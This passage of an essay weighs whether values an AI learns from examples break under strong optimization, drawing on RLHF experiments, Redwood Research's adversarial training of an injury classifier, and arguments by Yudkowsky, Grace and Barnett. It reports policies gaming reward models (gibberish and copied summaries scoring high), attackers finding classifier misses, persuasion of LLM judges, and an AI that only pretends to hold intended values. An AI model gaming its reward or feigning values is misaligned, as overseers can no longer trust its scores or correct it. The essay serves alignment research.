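4. An AI pursuing values that it learned from examples would optimize strongly for them, so its values would break too.

The experiments leave little doubt that optimization can find such texts. They are much weaker evidence for the general claim about learned concepts, and even weaker evidence for the claim about an AI's values.

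### From missing values to imperfect proxies

The best-known earlier version of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that human value has many parts and that an AI lacking just one of them could make the future worthless. An AI with every human value except boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. An AI that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, might spend its time having that feeling without discovering anything. Yudkowsky writes, "A single blow and all value shatters", but adds that not every blow would do this.

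Later writers make a similar point about proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what someone wants. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) use the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. His wish expressed his desire for gold but left out everything else he cared about.

The gibberish fits this older version of the argument well because the reward left out coherence and relevance. The policy would probably have neglected both to some degree even if the classifier had measured sentiment perfectly. To show that a *learned* concept failed, the pessimist also needs evidence that the classifier misjudged sentiment itself.

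### What the sentiment classifier had learned

The classifier was small, even for 2019. It had 6 layers and a vector size of 512, while the main policy had 36 layers and a vector size of 1,280. That is about 19 million parameters against 708 million, excluding the vocabulary, by a standard estimate (12 × layers × vector size²).

The model had also learned from a single kind of text, and its labels recorded whether a customer liked a product, which is quite different from anything people would call a value. For example, a favorable review of a mousetrap would be labeled positive regardless of the harm to mice.

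Gibberish has no correct sentiment label, so the classifier's mistake was to be confident. It should have given meaningless text log-odds near 0, not +8. Its training gave it little reason to do so, because every review it saw was either positive or negative. A third label for text that is neither, like the one Casper and colleagues added to their classifier of true and false claims, would have allowed it to label gibberish correctly.

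The same study offers some evidence that a larger model would have done better. For the policy that labelers preferred, Ziegler and colleagues built the reward model by adding one new layer to the 774-million-parameter language model. Training it on 20,000 human choices instead of 5,000 hardly improved the resulting policy, which won 52% of comparisons against the 5,000-choice version. A plausible explanation is that the language model already represented something close to happiness in fiction, so a few thousand examples were enough to connect it to a score. But this reward model was larger than the Amazon classifier and was also trained on labels for the intended quality, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

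A large model may also represent a concept more accurately than the score developers read from it suggests. Some reward models gave "homosexuals" one of their lowest scores. The underlying language models can presumably tell a group's name from an insult, but the final score depends on what the reward model learned from the preference labels. A search that exploits this score may have found a fault in a thin scoring layer, even though the model's underlying concept is much better.

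### Faulty concept or faulty objective

An optimized text can be bad for two reasons. The classifier's concept may be faulty, so that it calls a text positive when people would not. Or the objective may be faulty, so that people agree the text is positive but don't want text that is only positive. To tell which, researchers can show people the optimized text and ask them the question the classifier was trained to answer.

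By that test, the stories that all ended in weddings are weak evidence of a bad concept. A wedding party is a happy event, so most readers would probably have agreed with the score. The failure came from rewarding the happiest possible ending for every story.

Failures can also come from the labels. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human choices. It learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but the researchers also suspected that labelers were checking mainly for copying because it was quick. If so, the reward model had correctly learned the labelers' standard, which wasn't the one the researchers wanted.

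| What the optimized model wrote | Would people agree with the score? | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish scored as positive | No, though it has no correct label | Concept and objective |
| Stories that end in weddings | Probably | Objective |
| Film reviews full of stock praise | Yes, raters also found them more positive | Objective |
| Summaries copied from the source | Yes, labelers preferred them | Labels, probably |
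| Invalid Sudoku grids ending in 7 | No | Concept, because of planted examples |

An AI that pursues the wrong objective does as much damage as one with a confused concept, but the two problems need different fixes. If the objective is at fault, a better concept of happiness won't help, and developers need to reward the other things they care about or limit how far the policy can go. If the concept is at fault, more varied examples or a larger model might fix it.

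### Rare errors and strong selection

The pessimist has a stronger case about selection. Suppose a text's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 respectively. If a program picks the highest-scoring of a million texts, the winner's true quality will average 4.35 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.86 if the program could measure quality directly. The errors make the search less effective, but the winner is still excellent.

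Now suppose that one text in 100,000, whatever its quality, also gets 20 extra points by mistake. About ten of the million texts will get this bonus, and one of them will almost certainly have the highest score. The true quality of the top-scoring text now averages only about 1.4. But the correlation between score and quality across all million texts barely falls, from 0.894 to 0.893, so a held-out test would look the same in both cases.

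A search can look for such errors among a huge number of possible texts. Even if the Amazon classifier overrated only one in $10^{100}$ of the possible 24-token continuations, it would overrate more than a trillion of them. A search won't necessarily find these errors, and a KL penalty keeps most of them out of reach.

Imperfect concepts don't always fail under optimization, though. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of an option $s$, and let $\hat U(s)$ be a learned estimate that is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. If $s^*$ is the best option and $\hat s$ is the one with the highest estimate, then

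$$U(\hat s)\;\ge\;\hat U(\hat s)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat U(s^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;U(s^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

The chosen option is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, however hard the program searches. This guarantee requires the error to be small on every option, while a held-out test measures only the average error on ordinary ones. The Amazon classifier clearly didn't meet this condition. Some much larger scorers also fail it, such as the reward model whose score for "LOVE" nearly doubled when asterisks surrounded the word.

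### Typical faces and the most face-like image

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that learned values would have dangerous errors. People's values differ, and Grace doesn't think a future shaped by someone else's values would necessarily be a disaster. An AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse. For Grace, the danger depends on how far learned values are from human ones, and more training data should reduce that distance. The exception is an AI that only pretends to have the values its developers wanted, since its real values could be almost anything.

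Grace also compares values with faces. Yudkowsky's examples completely remove one component of human values, such as boredom, and a face without a nose would look badly wrong too. But image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace thinks a person writing down human values from memory might omit boredom in the same way. A model that learns from many examples makes other, smaller mistakes.

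Critics replied that Grace was looking at the wrong images, because a generator produces typical faces, while an AI pursuing a goal would look for the outcome that scores highest. They said a closer test would be to search for the image that a face detector rates as most face-like, and they expected that image to look hardly human. Defenders of the analogy answered that nobody uses image generators this way, and that a generator's most probable image is an ordinary face.

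The sentiment experiments include both situations. With a strong KL penalty, the policy resembles an image generator that produces typical faces, and without one it resembles a search for the most face-like image. The same classifier guided the policy usefully with the penalty but led it to produce gibberish without it, so the dispute is partly about how strongly a future AI would optimize for the value concepts it has learned.

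A strange optimum also doesn't prove that a concept is useless. Nobody knows which image would most strongly activate a person's ability to recognize faces, and it might look bizarre, but that person can still recognize friends easily. Faces are an easier case than outcomes, though, because people judge faces very well but can approve of an outcome that only looks good. Examples of human approval would contain those mistakes, as the labels for the copied summaries probably did.

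Some alignment researchers reject the inference that an AI's own values would fail as these classifiers did. In the experiments, the classifier was separate from the policy, and training rewarded the policy for anything that raised the score. A child who cares only about a parent's opinion of how hard they work gains by fooling the parent, but a child who cares about working hard gains nothing by fooling anyone, including themselves. Likewise, an AI that valued kindness would have a reason to avoid plans that merely set off its own kindness detector, because those plans wouldn't lead to kindness.

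This is a good objection to treating the gibberish as a preview of how such an AI would behave, but it doesn't remove the problem of selection. An AI that compares many plans will tend to choose ones it has overrated by accident, even if it isn't looking for them. Developers would also need a training method that reliably produces the first kind of child, and one that rewards high scores from a grader may well produce the second.

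### Language models that can tell good outcomes from bad

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separates two problems: obtaining a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones, and making an AI care about what that function measures. Barnett argues that progress on the first had been faster than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had led people to expect.

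Barnett cites GPT-4, then one of the newest language models, which usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else. Barnett contrasts this with a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares illustrated AI risk with the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett doesn't expect near-future AI to fail so badly at tasks like this, and predicts that people will be able to ask a model to judge an outcome and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

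According to Barnett's summary of MIRI's reply, MIRI's researchers always expected a capable AI to understand human values and thought the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett accepts that understanding and caring are different, but says that MIRI had also presented getting an AI to understand human values as hard.

Classifier experiments are relevant to the function Barnett describes because he suggests that people could, hypothetically, connect it to a program that maximizes its output, as Ziegler and colleagues did with a sentiment classifier. A function that matches ordinary people's judgments on ordinary questions might still fail when a program searches for whatever it rates highest. These experiments can't show whether an AI cares about anything.

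The closest evidence about language-model judges is mixed. In Motwani and colleagues' experiment with short stories, the judge's reward stopped tracking quality, but the stories did not become nonsense. In Meta's tests, a second model could persuade judges to abandon most of their verdicts on borderline statements. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand a judge better than a human, and people might also change their verdicts under such pressure. If so, human-level judgment may not be enough for a function that a powerful optimizer is maximizing.

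### An attempt to make one concept robust

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to get an AI to apply one narrow concept reliably. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* presents the project as an experiment on whether an AI would learn the boundaries of a human category from a few examples, need millions, or never get close enough to be safe. Researchers had mostly debated this question as philosophy.

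In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognize physical injury in fiction. A language model added a sentence to a short passage of fan fiction, and the classifier rejected any sentence that seemed to introduce an injury or make one worse. The model tried again until the classifier accepted a sentence. The researchers chose injury because it was simple enough for non-experts to label and for a fairly small model to learn.

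Researchers first trained a classifier on ordinary examples, then hired people to write descriptions of injuries that it would miss. They used GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful ones. Later, they gave the writers a tool that suggested word changes and ranked them by how much they lowered the classifier's score, which made the process a trigger search directed by a person. They repeatedly retrained the classifier on the examples these attacks produced.

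| Source of the training examples | Examples | Share that labelers called injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction with generated sentences | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by people to fool the classifier | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases of those by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten by people with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

People could submit a handwritten example only if they believed it was injurious and the classifier gave it less than a 5% chance of being so. Labelers agreed with the writers less than half the time. Even with a concept as plain as injury, a search for mistakes turns up many cases that people disagree about, and those cases make a classifier look worse than it is.

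The first classifier, trained without any attacks, cut the share of generated sentences that were injurious from about 2.4% to about 0.003% in ordinary use. Its cautious threshold rejected a third of the sentences, with a negligible effect on the quality of the writing. The final classifier's rate was 0.002%, but the 0.003% figure rests on only two failures, too few to tell whether the extra training had helped.

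This result involves very little optimization. A filter that accepts a fraction $a$ of a model's output shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of $\log(1/a)$, or about 0.4 nats when it rejects a third. The sentiment policy trained on human choices had a KL target of 10 nats.

The attackers tested the classifiers much harder, and they kept finding failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues report that retraining roughly halved the rate at which people could produce these failures. After publication, one of the researchers used the tool to find a blatant injury that the classifier missed in about 40 minutes. The team concluded that it had fallen well short of its original goal of a classifier that would never let an injury through.

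The project supports the pessimist on one important point. The classifier very rarely failed on ordinary text, but people who searched hard for failures still found them, even though the concept was simple and the researchers had set out to protect it. The project is weaker evidence that learned concepts *must* fail. The team later found that its classifier hadn't even fitted the adversarial examples, and blamed this partly on using a small model. It also retrained the classifier only once while people were using the tool, so users could keep repeating tricks that worked. Some of the misses may also have been failures of reading comprehension, which are weak evidence about a more capable model that understands the sentence.

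### A stronger test

A better experiment would keep the concept and the search effort fixed and change only the model and its training data. Researchers could take language models from one family, ranging from perhaps 100 million to 100 billion parameters, and train each on the same labels for one concept, such as whether a character acts kindly. In a separate comparison, they would keep the model fixed and vary the number of labels and the range of labeled texts. Raters would need an option for text that is meaningless or has nothing to do with kindness, so that gibberish has a correct label.

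The search would use the same text generator and score the same number of candidates for every classifier. It should be repeated with different numbers of candidates, say 100, 10,000 and a million, because testing only one number wouldn't reveal whether a larger model prevents the failure or only makes it take longer to find. Running each search with and without a fluency limit would separate errors on strange text from errors on text that someone might write.

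People would then rate the winning texts, mixed with ordinary ones so that they couldn't tell which were which. The raters shouldn't be the people who supplied the training labels, because the classifier may have learned those people's quirks. They would judge separately whether the character is kind, whether the text makes sense and whether it is a good story. The concept is faulty if they see no kindness in a text that the classifier scores at 99%, while the objective is faulty if they find the text kind but a terrible story.

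The researchers could also prompt each model with the question in words and compare its answer with the trained score. If the score rates a text as very kind but the model's written answer calls it nonsense, the fault is probably in how the researchers read out the concept.

If the gap between the classifier's score and human ratings shrank steadily towards zero as models got larger, even at the highest level of optimization effort, that would be strong evidence against the fragility argument. A gap that stopped shrinking would support it. The experiments with a "gold" reward model can't settle this because they included no human ratings of the optimized text.

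A manageable sample would be enough. With 200 winning texts per condition, the difference between 80% and 90% human agreement would be about 2.8 standard errors, which could be detected fairly reliably. The texts would have to come from separate searches, because copies of the same string count as a single example.

A human control would be the most informative addition. Writers could try to produce texts that one panel of people rates as very kind, and a second panel could then rate the top-scoring texts. If the second panel often disagreed with the first, people's concept of kindness would also fail when writers search for texts that score highly on it. It would then be fair to judge a model by how much sooner its concept fails than people's does.
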